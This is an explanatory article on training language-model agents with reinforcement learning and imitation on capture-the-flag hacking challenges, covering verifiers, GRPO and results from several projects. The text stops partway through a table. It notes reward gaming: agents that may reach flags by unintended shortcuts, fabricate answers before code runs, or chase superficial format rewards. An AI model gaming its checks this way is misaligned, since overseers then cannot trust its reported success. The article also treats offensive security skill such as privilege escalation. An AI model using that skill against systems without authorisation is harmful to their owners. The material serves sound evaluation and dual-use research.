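# Reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag tasks: how it raises AI hacking skill, how that skill is measured, and who benefits

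## What are capture-the-flag challenges and agentic coding environments?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a computer-security exercise in which the solver recovers a hidden string of text, called the flag, by exploiting a weakness planted in a program, a website or an encrypted message. Hackers and students have practised on these puzzles since the 1990s. More recently, AI researchers have begun using them to train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which can also write code. The researchers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

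A model that learns to find weaknesses in software is useful to the people who maintain the software and to people who want to break into it. Much of the debate about this kind of training concerns how much skill at solving puzzles transfers to real systems, and which group gains more.

### The competitions

The name comes from the outdoor game. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021), in *CTF Events*, a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, trace the contest at the DEF CON hacker conference back to 1996. Order of the Overflow, a team that later ran that contest, credits it with popularising the whole idea and with introducing both the board of separate puzzles and the qualifying round. (This is an organiser's account of its own event, so some generosity is to be expected.)

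Attack-defence, the older of the two dominant capture-the-flag formats, grew out of "wargames" in military and hacker circles. Teams fight over a set of servers running vulnerable services and score points at regular intervals for each server they hold. A team therefore has to break into other machines while patching its own. The rules usually require the services to stay available so that a team can't protect itself by switching them off.

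The jeopardy format drops the fighting. Teams get a set of stand-alone puzzles, solve them in roughly any order, and submit each flag for points. This is now the usual format, as Janse van Rensburg and Baker found when they examined 22 notable events closely and 879 public ones statistically. Their account of the common categories comes down to this:

| Category | What the solver receives | What the solver has to do |
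|---|---|---|
| Web | A running website, often with a database behind it | Exploit a flaw in the pages so that the site gives up the flag |
| Cryptography | An encrypted message, or a service with a flawed cipher | Break the encryption or make the service leak its key |
| Reverse engineering | A compiled program, usually with no server to attack | Work out what the code does and extract the flag from it |
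| Binary exploitation ("pwn") | Access to a remote service, sometimes with its program file or source code | Make the running program misbehave until it reveals the flag |
| Forensics | A file, drive or traffic recording in an obscure or damaged format | Identify the format and find the hidden data |

The same study describes jeopardy contests as more game-like and less representative of real security work than attack-defence, though well-chosen challenges can narrow the gap. Jeopardy contests are very convenient for training AI because each puzzle stands alone and one player's attempt doesn't affect anyone else's. However, an ordinary jeopardy puzzle never requires the solver to patch anything.

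Computers were competing in attack-and-defence CTFs before language models could write working code. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, describes it as the first all-computer CTF tournament, with seven systems competing over 96 rounds for nearly $4 million in prizes. Each system had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them and patch them without human help. The teams relied on purpose-built techniques such as fuzzing (feeding a program masses of odd inputs until it crashes) and symbolic execution (working out mathematically which inputs lead to which parts of the code). The winner, Mayhem, then entered the human contest at DEF CON. The organisers' table, LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), lists it last of fifteen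 teams, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555, but only about 1,300 points behind the team in fourteenth place.

### Agents, harnesses and environments

The company ForAllSecure built Mayhem specifically for automated attack and defence. Current systems start from a general-purpose language model, which can't hack much on its own because it takes in a prompt and returns text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe how the agent observes the current state (say, the output of its last command), selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to decide what to do next. They also warn that researchers use "agent" inconsistently, for anything from one model with one tool to a team of models with separate roles. Here it means a single model in such a loop.

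The harness is the software that runs the loop. It supplies the tools, executes the model's commands and passes back the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A poor score can therefore come from either.

The environment is the place where the agent acts. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, define it by the actions open to the model (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and by the surrounding context that determines what those actions do, such as files and the state of an application. Developers often ship it as a container, a sealed package of software that behaves the same way on any machine. A task within the environment consists of a prompt, which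 states the goal, and a verifier, the program that decides whether the agent reached it. (Many sources call the verifier a "grader".)

Their example from ordinary programming is a code repository frozen at a moment when some of its tests fail. The agent gets an operating system and tools and must fix the bug, and the verifier runs the tests. A CTF environment has a similar structure, with a vulnerable service or an encrypted file instead of the buggy repository and a check for the flag instead of the tests. In both cases the agent reads files, writes scripts, runs them and reacts to error messages, so training on either plausibly exercises many of the same habits.

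Most of the people Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with much of the effort going into verifiers that a model can't fool.

### Why a flag makes a good target

A flag is useful for training because it is hard to guess and easy to check. Contest organisers wanted both properties too. With a standard format, players know when they have succeeded and organisers can automate scoring without judges. A random string avoids two problems with other kinds of flag. Some contests use a phrase or a joke, which Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider open to guessing, particularly once a player has recovered half of it. Others ask a question with a factual answer, which they describe as a frequent source of confusion.

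In a programming task, both well-designed and poorly designed code can pass the tests, as a researcher quoted by Barber and Denain complains. Anthropic lists a related weakness of automatic checks in general: they can reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. A flag is a single correct string, and a computer can compare it with the agent's answer almost instantly. But the check doesn't show how the agent got the flag, so an agent that found it in a carelessly placed file would score the same as one that broke the cipher.

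### A Caesar cipher, step by step

The Caesar cipher is about the simplest encryption there is: shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, included it among the puzzle types in Random-Crypto, their automatically generated training set. The generator picks a shift between 1 and 25, invents a random flag, encrypts it and wraps the result in a short story. Suppose the agent receives the text `mshn{xtgyarwh}`, along with the information that it hides a flag of the form `flag{...}`. A successful attempt might go like this:

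1. The model reads the prompt and writes that the text looks like a Caesar cipher, which has only 25 possible shifts.
2. It writes a few lines of Python that undo each shift in turn and print the result.
3. The harness runs the script in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer system) and returns 25 lines of output.
4. The model reads them. Undoing a shift of six gives `gmbh{rnasulqb}`, which is no use. Undoing seven gives `flag{qmzrtkpa}`, which has the right form.
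5. The model submits that string, and the verifier compares it with the stored flag.

The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including the model's reasoning, its script, the output and the final answer. The verifier returns a number called the reward. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if the strings match exactly and 0 otherwise.

Guessing the flag is impractical because eight random lower-case letters allow 26⁸ combinations, about 209 billion, while the method above needs only 25 trials. An agent that earns the reward has therefore almost certainly recovered the flag from something in the environment. Early in their training runs, Muzsai and colleagues often saw the model write valid code and then give a made-up answer without waiting for the code to run. Such an attempt earns no reward, however convincing it looks, because the answer must exactly match the stored flag.

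Because language models pick their words partly at random, the same model may solve a puzzle on one try and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If it succeeds on a given task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

for that task, and the score for a whole test is the average over tasks. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% on it but a pass@8 of about 57%. So a high pass@8 can describe a rather unreliable agent. To catch this, Muzsai and colleagues also count the tasks that a model solves in at least five of eight attempts, and the one-in-ten model would manage that less than once in a thousand times. Anthropic recommends pass@k where a single success is enough, and a stricter measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed,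 where users need consistency.

The average also doesn't show how consistently a model solves each task. A model that always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k. A model with an even chance of solving each task also scores 50% at k = 1, but 99.6% at k = 8. Comparing scores with different values of k is therefore nearly meaningless.

### Learning from rewards and learning from examples

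Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses the verifier's score as the training signal. In the older approach, developers collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey of the field, describes RLVR as replacing those human judgments with a deterministic function *v(p, y)*, which takes a prompt *p* and the model's response *y* and returns a whole number from 0 to a maximum *K*, which is 1 for a plain flag check.

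Training then repeats a cycle in which the model attempts the same challenge several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of steps found in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to tell the model which steps mattered. Over many challenges, helpful habits, such as running a script before answering, appear more often in attempts that earn the reward, so training strengthens them.

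The method needs tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The GRPO algorithm scores each attempt against the others at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail or all succeed. Several people Barber and Denain spoke to want tasks that the model already solves 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce recorded examples piece by piece, in this case trajectories that ended with the right flag. One good trajectory is enough to learn from, and no verifier has to run during training. The drawback is that a person or another model must first solve the puzzle, and the model being trained learns that solver's route whether or not it was a good one. With RLVR, the model can find a route that nobody recorded. Barber and Denain report that SFT makes most sense where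 good examples are plentiful and reliable checking is hard. CTF challenges are close to the opposite case, since checking a flag takes almost no effort.

Developers combine SFT and reinforcement learning, and the survey describes a standard sequence in which SFT comes first. That order makes sense because reinforcement learning needs early successes, and a model that can't yet operate its tools will rarely reach a flag by luck. Successful trajectories from reinforcement learning can also become examples for a later round of SFT.

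Early evidence on what RLVR adds came from mathematics. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training openly published models, applied it to school-level word problems, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. The gains were modest and concentrated in the skills the verifier tested. For a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), accuracy on the word problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the average over a wider set of tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model already scored 93.5% on the word problems and did not improve. The researchers also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's, but this did worse than the verifier alone and seemed mainly to add noise, which is one reason to prefer clean checks like a flag.

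### Dual use

Security skill is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. OpenAI acknowledges that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, makes the same point about agents that find zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the people who could fix them. Whether such an agent benefits society depends on who controls it.

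One of the hypothetical tasks in Anthropic's guide shows the overlap. It asks a coding agent to repair a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. Before it can change anything, the agent has to find where in the code the check goes wrong. If the same login system appeared in a CTF contest, with a flag on the page behind it, the solver would have to find the same mistake. Up to this point, the defender and the attacker do identical work, and an observer reading the two trajectories might not be able to tell them apart.

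After that, the attacker needs an exploit, an input that uses the flaw to do something the system should not allow (here, submitting an empty password), while the defender needs a patch that closes the hole and leaves everything else working. Nie and colleagues say repair agents must locate the defect, write a fix, run tests and preserve what the program does. An ordinary jeopardy challenge rewards the agent for getting in, whether or not it could also write the patch. To reward repair, a developer needs a different verifier, which in this example checks that the patched system rejects an empty password and still accepts the correct one.

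## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to solve security challenges?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. After the verifier scores an attempt, the training algorithm must calculate which tokens to make more likely, which to make less likely, and by how much. On a CTF challenge it has very little information for this, because the only score arrives at the end, after the model may have written and run several scripts.

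### The GRPO calculation

Muzsai and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older approach trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the model should expect. GRPO does without the critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average serves as the expected reward. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

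Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, mean(r) is the average reward in the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. A positive advantage means the attempt scored above the model's average on that task.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a challenge with a plain flag check, and two of them succeed. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had succeeded, each would have received +0.38, and the one failure −2.65. So GRPO gives the most weight to attempts whose outcome is unusual for the model on that task.

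The algorithm gives every token in an attempt the advantage of the whole attempt, and raises or lowers that token's probability accordingly. Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too fast. Clipping stops rewarding further movement in one direction once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction (20%, say) from its old value. A penalty also discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Some later recipes drop this penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics before other subjects, does so to encourage exploration.

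An agent's trajectory also contains text that the model didn't write, such as the output of its scripts, and the algorithm has to skip that text. In *CyAgent*, a student project at Stanford, Li did this with a mask that marks which tokens the model wrote.

Giving every token the same advantage is crude. In the Caesar cipher example, a model that first tried the wrong cipher and then found the flag would get equal credit for both steps. Over many groups this should partly even out, since wasted steps also appear in failed attempts. But longer attempts contain more steps to sort out, and *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, treats this as a central difficulty. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises a related worry that when a flag check is used to approve trajectories for training, nobody looks at how the agent reached the flag before the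 attempt is used.

One alternative is to score each step separately. *DeepSeekMath* reports that, on mathematics, having a second model score every reasoning step worked better than giving a single score at the end. Scoring steps is probably harder for hacking, where a command that returns nothing useful may still have ruled something out.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator in the formula 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) All the advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight attempts succeed, because every reward again equals the mean.

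Most groups of attempts at a hard task contain no success, so the model gets the least training signal on the tasks where it has the most to learn. This is called the sparse-reward problem. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. The other 92% of groups use as much computing time and produce no learning. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred contains a success.

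An obvious response is to keep trying until a success turns up. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, works out what this costs. If p is the model's success rate on a task, the expected number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

That comes to 3 attempts at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and about 100 at 1%.

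*DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, samples more tasks than it needs and discards the groups in which every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded. Each update then uses only groups with mixed results, which the model can learn from. In the paper's own tests, the model reached the same performance sooner. Such comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that researchers usually count only the learning steps, though the amount of sampling may be several times larger than those steps suggest.

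Discarding useless groups also can't help a model that never succeeds. Li trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, on Cybench, a collection of 40 tasks from real CTF competitions. The first run covered only the opening part of one forensics challenge. In three hours the model made about 80 attempts, and all of them scored 0. Li rewrote the prompt to tell the model more clearly when to answer, then trained it for another eight hours, but about 350 more attempts also scored 0. Two other challenges had the same result. Li used a method with a critic, but that also has nothing to learn from if the reward never changes. If the model's true success rate had been 1%, the chance of 350 failures in a row would have been only about 3%, so the rate was probably below 1%.

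Li noticed that the model had often run every command it needed to infer the answer, but then ran another command or tried a different approach. The verifier gave these attempts a 0, the same score it would give complete nonsense.

### Partial credit and easier starts

Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for progress towards the goal. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) examines two ways to do this outside security. One scores a generated sequence by its edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn it into the target. In the other, a second model gives a mathematical solution partial credit for containing any of five key components.

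Edit distance makes little sense as a reward when the flag is random, because a guess that shares four letters with the right answer is no closer to breaking the cipher. Researchers can reward useful behaviour instead. *Pentest-R1* (2025), for example, trained an agent on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from the student contest picoCTF, giving it small rewards at each step for valid actions and penalties for errors.

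*unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) instead plants eight flags in each container. The model gets credit for each flag it finds, so an attempt can partly succeed without anyone judging the quality of its steps. If, for illustration, the model has an independent 1% chance of finding each flag on each attempt, a group of eight attempts has 64 chances to find one. The probability of finding at least one is then about 47%, compared with about 8% if each container held a single flag.

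Their reward also deducts points for each turn the model uses. By default, a flag earns fifteen points, each turn deducts one, and each wrong submission deducts another. Attempts in a group that finds no flags can therefore still receive different rewards, which gives the model a training signal. But the highest reward in such a group tends to go to the attempt that stopped soonest, which may not be the right behavior to teach. Bradway and colleagues picked this reward without comparing it with others and leave that comparison to future work.

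A curriculum makes training easier at first and harder later. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, sorts curricula by what they vary. The most familiar kind moves from easy tasks to hard ones. Others change the scoring, starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing. For code, that could mean rewarding the share of tests passed at first, then rewarding only solutions that pass every test.

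Training can also use a reverse curriculum, in which the agent starts close to the goal and then gradually further from it. On a CTF challenge, that might mean telling the agent at first which file is vulnerable. *Depth Before Breadth* argues that this method still doesn't isolate which early actions produced the result.

The most direct remedy is to show the model the answer. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained models on threat-intelligence work, such as matching a description of a software flaw to its standard code. When none of eight attempts was fully correct, their system gave the model the right answer and asked it for a short explanation. Filters removed explanations that were wrong or that showed the model had been given the answer. The model then trained on the rest as if it had seen only the original question. Averaged over four models and 12 tests, this method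 scored 4.3 percentage points higher than plain GRPO. These tasks don't require an exploit, so the result may not carry over to CTF challenges, where explaining a known flag is much easier than finding it.

### Generating thousands of puzzles

Cybench has 40 tasks and NYU CTF Bench, another common test, has 200. A training run that needs thousands of tasks would have to repeat them many times, and a model trained on the same flag often enough can memorise it. Procedural generation avoids this by using a program to build each task from a template and fill in random details, so the answer is different every time.

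Muzsai and colleagues built Random-Crypto, a dataset with 50 puzzle types in eight families. The puzzles range from classical ciphers to badly configured modern encryption, such as encryption that uses prime numbers that are too small. The researchers generated 5,000 tasks for training and set aside 50 for testing. They solved at least one example of each type by hand to confirm it was solvable, but did not check the training tasks individually. They graded the types as easy, medium or hard. An easy one takes a person minutes without complex scripting, while a hard one may require advanced cryptography or analyzing letter frequencies.

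Since the training and test tasks come from the same generator, an "unseen" test task can have a new key and flag but still belong to a type the model has practised. A good score on such a task shows that the model can solve new examples of a familiar puzzle, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar types of cipher.

A few lines of code can produce a new cipher, but puzzles about a whole operating system are harder to generate. Bradway and colleagues used language models to write them. One model, working in a fresh container, invents a way to hide a flag using a single Unix feature, such as an obscure attribute attached to a decoy file. A second model turns this method into two reusable scripts, one to hide a flag and one to recover it. The researchers keep the task only if a plain search of the disk fails to find the flag and the recovery script works in a new directory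 with a new flag.

Of 750 attempts at writing such a task, 656 (about 87%) passed the checks. When the researchers reproduced an earlier method, which also required the language model to build the entire container, only about 17% passed the same checks. Most of those failures came from building the container or validating the tests, and few came from writing the task. After removing duplicates and grouping similar scripts, the researchers had 155 distinct hiding techniques.

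The training program uses a pool of 50 techniques at a time. After each batch, it replaces the ones the model solves most often with those it has seen least, creating an automatic curriculum. Forty batches of GRPO raised the solve rate of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, from 11.6% to 43.6% on a test of 15 skills excluded from training.

### The Random-Crypto training run

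Muzsai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and gave it a tool for running Python. The model could call the tool up to four times per attempt. Each training step used four tasks with eight attempts at each, and a run lasted about 250 steps. That makes about 8,000 attempts in all, a tiny number by the standards of commercial training. They compared three runs:

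- one without hints
- one in which each task came with a hint
- a curriculum, with hints for the first 130 steps and none for the remaining 121

The reward had four parts: 1.0 for a correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without an error, 0.2 for a valid tool call, and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. (Running code earned 0.3 in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, which Muzsai and colleagues revised that August.) An attempt that did everything right except find the flag could earn 0.8 out of a possible 1.8.

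The smaller rewards give the model something to learn from before it can solve any tasks, but they can also draw it away from solving them. When the researchers included harder tasks in early experiments, the model settled too soon on the superficial rewards and became worse at solving problems overall. They therefore trained it on 1,700 easy tasks.

The GRPO formula may explain why this happened. If all eight attempts at a hard task miss the flag, seven might earn 0.2 for a valid tool call, while the eighth earns 0.3 because it also puts its wrong answer in the right format. The mean is 0.2125 and the standard deviation about 0.033, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. A single success in a group of eight would get the same advantage if only finding the flag were rewarded, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a tenth of a point for formatting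 and a full point for solving the task. On easy tasks, some attempts find the flag and the large reward dominates the comparison, but on hard tasks the attempts may differ only in the small rewards.

*Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correct answers and omits format rewards, on the grounds that they can hinder exploration. That seems the better choice for a model that already follows instructions well, but Llama-3.1-8B often made up an answer before its code had run. Muzsai and colleagues kept the format rewards and added a penalty for answers that came immediately after a tool call.

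The model learned the answer format first and learned to solve challenges more slowly. The share of answers in the correct format rose from about 40% to nearly 80%, and the share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to about 56%. Around 95% of tool calls were valid throughout, because the researchers had already worked hard on the prompt. The reward from correct flags roughly tripled over the full run.

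### Results and inconsistencies

The two versions of the paper report rather different results. The row for the untrained model below shows the final scores minus the reported gains. "5 of 8" means the share of tasks that the model solved in at least five of eight attempts.

| Training run | June 2025, easy tasks: pass@8 | June 2025, easy tasks: 5 of 8 | August 2025: pass@8 | August 2025: 5 of 8 |
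|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (implied) | 35% | 24% | 10% | 2% |
| Without hints | 41% | 24% | 88% | 24% |
| With hints | 88% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Curriculum | 88% | 35% | 90% | 14% |

The paper's text gives a starting pass@8 of 35%, while the August tables imply 10%, which is also the figure on the project's website, *Random-Crypto*. Different test sets probably account for much of the gap. The June figures cover only the easy tasks, and the percentages fit a set of 17, whereas the August figures fit the full set of 50. But this doesn't explain why the June figures show the untrained model solving about four easy tasks in at least five of eight attempts, when a separate table for all 50 tasks implies that it did so on only one. The prompt or another setting may have changed between the tests.

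The June and August results differ on how much hints help, as well as on the size of the headline gain. In June, training without hints added only about one task out of 17, so hints looked essential. In August, training without hints did almost as well as training with them on pass@8 and clearly better on the stricter measure. Because these results conflict and each setting apparently had just one run, it's hard to say how much the hints matter.

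The trained model was also unreliable. In the August results for training with hints, it solved 45 of 50 tasks (90%) at least once in eight attempts, but only 7 (14%) in at least five of the eight. If every task were equally hard for it, that pass@8 of 90% would mean success on about one attempt in four. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, without extra training. With the Python tool, o3 solved 92% of the tasks at least once and 38% at least five times, even though content moderation often interrupted its attempts.

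Transfer to other puzzles was weaker. In the August version, the researchers tested the agents on 120 picoCTF tasks from several categories. Pass@8 was 18% after training with hints or with the curriculum, and 8% after training without hints. The untrained model's score is again unclear, since the text gives 10% and the table implies 7%, so the better runs solved roughly ten to thirteen more tasks than it did. The June version used only eight picoCTF cryptography tasks, so its reported gain of 13 percentage points came from solving one more task.

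These low scores may partly reflect the harness. Of the 120 tasks, 95 come with files such as compiled programs, network recordings or images, which the agent couldn't process efficiently. The best runs solved about 22 tasks, close to the 25 that come without such files, though the solved tasks may not be the same ones.

A third test, with 135 multiple-choice questions on cryptography, is harder to interpret. The curriculum run raised pass@8 from about 4% to 19%, and the other two runs made almost no difference. But if each question has one right answer, a program that guessed randomly among eight options would be right at least once in eight tries about two-thirds of the time. A score of 19% therefore suggests that the agent was still struggling to give a usable answer, and the improvement may be a poor measure of its knowledge of cryptography.

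Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and was weak at this work before training. Experiments on it can show that the method has an effect on a small budget, but not how much a stronger model would gain. They are also useful for studying how partial rewards go wrong, because a weak model often earns no other kind. Muzsai and colleagues attribute the improvement to more reliable tool use and code writing, and a newer model would already have much of that reliability. Researchers disagree more widely about whether such training adds new ability or only reliability. On mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* found signs only of greater reliability. A newer model would probably also solve many of these puzzles on all eight attempts in a group, which would give GRPO nothing to learn from. Developers who train more recent models on security tasks, from the 4-billion-parameter PrivEsc-LLM to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, therefore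 need challenges that those models still sometimes fail.

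## How far can such training take a small open model?

Generated puzzles are plentiful, but they repeat a limited number of patterns. Real contest challenges are more varied, but they are harder to train on because organisers usually switch off the servers soon after a contest ends. Often only the challenge's files and some write-ups, which are players' accounts of how they solved it, survive. Two projects from 2025, CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero, turned this material into training data and taught small open-weight models by imitation. PrivEsc-LLM, from 2026, used generated tasks instead, focused on one narrow skill, and added reinforcement learning after imitation.

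### Rebuilding old challenges

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, turned 658 public challenges into working containers. The challenges cover 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025 and came from a teaching archive that Arizona State University developed. An expert can take an hour to set up one challenge by hand, but the researchers' automated pipeline, CTF-Forge, can process the whole collection in minutes. It gives each challenge's files to a language model, which decides whether the challenge needs a server and writes the configuration that builds and starts the container.

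Of the 658 challenges, 650 passed automatic checks in all three runs of the pipeline. The checks tested whether the container started and its service answered over the network. Passing them doesn't prove that a challenge can be solved, so the researchers also tested a tenth of the challenges by hand.

Two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, then served as teachers. Each attempted the challenges six times, with up to 40 turns per attempt. Together they solved 274 challenges at least once and produced 1,006 successful trajectories. The researchers removed duplicates and kept at most two per challenge, so that easy challenges wouldn't dominate. They trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the remaining 486 trajectories.

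This was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The flag check determined which of the teachers' trajectories went into the training set, but the student models never attempted challenges or earned rewards during training. Zhuo and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a natural next step.

They tested the students on 323 tasks from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, and averaged the score over all tasks. The largest student reached 31.9%. The headline gain of 11.6 percentage points is based on a score of 20.3% for the untrained model. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give that score as 22.0%, which also matches their earlier work, so 9.9 points seems the safer figure for the gain.

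That is a rise from about 71 to 103 solved tasks. Half of the 32 extra solutions came from InterCode-CTF, whose puzzles are for high-school students. On Cybench, which draws on professional contests, the count rose from 2 to 7 out of 40.

The 32-billion-parameter student slightly outscored both of its teachers, which scored 30.3% and 24.5% on the same tests. This was possible because the student imitated only the teachers' successes, and the teachers had help that the student never saw.

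### Hints, varied environments and mixed teachers

Much of that help came from write-ups. Zhuo and colleagues collected 8,361 of them and matched 252 to 150 challenges in their set. They deleted any flags, put a write-up into the teacher's prompt as a hint, and then removed it from the recorded trajectory. Across six models, hints raised the average number of solved challenges from 168 to 217. The weakest model gained most in relative terms, going from 12.9% to 21.1%.

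Varying the environment also helped. Before each attempt, CTF-Forge could change network ports and file locations or add irrelevant code, while leaving the puzzle intact. After four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder had solved 211 challenges with these variations and 169 without them. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had solved 217 with them and 156 without. Zhuo and colleagues mainly credit broader exploration, but they also note that the language model sometimes configures a container badly, and rebuilding it with different settings gives the agent another chance at one that works.

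Both experiments counted the challenges that models solved while producing training data, so they show that write-ups make successful trajectories easier to collect. They don't establish the researchers' claim that write-ups are "crucial for training", because neither compared student models trained with and without the technique.

The experiment on mixed teachers trained separate students on each teacher's trajectories and on the two sets combined. The largest student scored 31.9% with the combined set, 31.3% with only DeepSeek-V3-0324's trajectories and 29.4% with only Qwen3-Coder's. The difference between the top two scores is about two tasks out of 323. The combined set also covered 274 challenges, while each teacher alone had solved 230 or fewer, so the benefit may come as much from more examples as from two styles of solution.

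*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* raises the concern that CTF-Dojo, specifically, did not examine how agents reached the flag. Two of the CTF-Dojo researchers did read a fifth of the trajectories, but they were looking for reasoning that repeated the hints, so an agent that reached the flag by an unintended shortcut could have passed their check.

### Training on imaginary terminals

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, a slightly earlier paper by the same five people, did without running challenges altogether. They produced the training data in four steps:

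1. They collected 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 challenges, excluding the competitions used in their tests. A language model filled in missing task descriptions and extracted the flags.
2. One copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 played the contestant. It saw the task description and the list of files, but not the write-up or the flag.
3. Another copy played the computer. It had the write-up and the flag, and it invented a plausible output for each command the contestant issued. When the contestant was stuck, it could slip in a short hint.
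4. Filters kept the conversations that reached the exact flag in the right format. A language model also compared each one with the write-up.

No command ever ran, so a step that worked in the simulation might fail on a real machine. The contestant rarely reached a flag without the hints. The researchers generated three conversations per write-up and kept the 9,464 that were short enough to train on.

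The training worked anyway. The table shows the share of the 323 test tasks that each model solved in a single attempt. Scores for the untrained models come from the Cyber-Zero paper.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | After CTF-Dojo (486 trajectories) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 trajectories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

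Cyber-Zero scored higher at every size, but it used more than nineteen times as many trajectories. In one of its experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model was trained on only a tenth of the challenges, which should be just over 900 trajectories. It scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below its 60.4% before training. The same model scored 71.4% after training on 486 trajectories from real containers. The gap is large, but I would not treat it as a clean measure of the value of real execution, because the challenges and teachers also differed.

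Neither project produced a model that was strong at hacking in general. The best Cyber-Zero model solved 82.4% of the high-school puzzles but only 13.5% of the university-level NYU CTF Bench. Zhuo and colleagues describe its overall score as comparable to the 37.2% scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that model dates from 2024.

### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) studies a single task in depth. The researchers, at TU Wien, a university in Vienna, trained Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, to perform privilege escalation on Linux. The agent starts with an ordinary user's account and has to gain the powers of root, the administrator account. An intruder typically attempts this after getting into a machine, so the task leaves out the initial break-in.

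The verifier checks for success using a random secret in a file that only root can read, which works like a flag. Ten generators create the training machines, and each generator plants one family of weakness, such as badly set permissions, exposed or reused passwords, or insecure scheduled jobs. The agent works in rounds, each consisting of one model response and the execution of any commands it requests.

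In the first stage, Normann and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to imitate a teacher, the larger open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher solved the generated tasks, and the student trained on 2,000 successful trajectories, 200 from each generator. They compared six ways of preparing these trajectories, varying how much of the teacher's reasoning they kept and whether the teacher could see the solution. Each figure below is the share of 500 validation runs in which the resulting student gained root within 20 rounds.

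| Reasoning kept in the trajectory | Teacher saw the solution | Teacher worked unaided |
|---|---|---|
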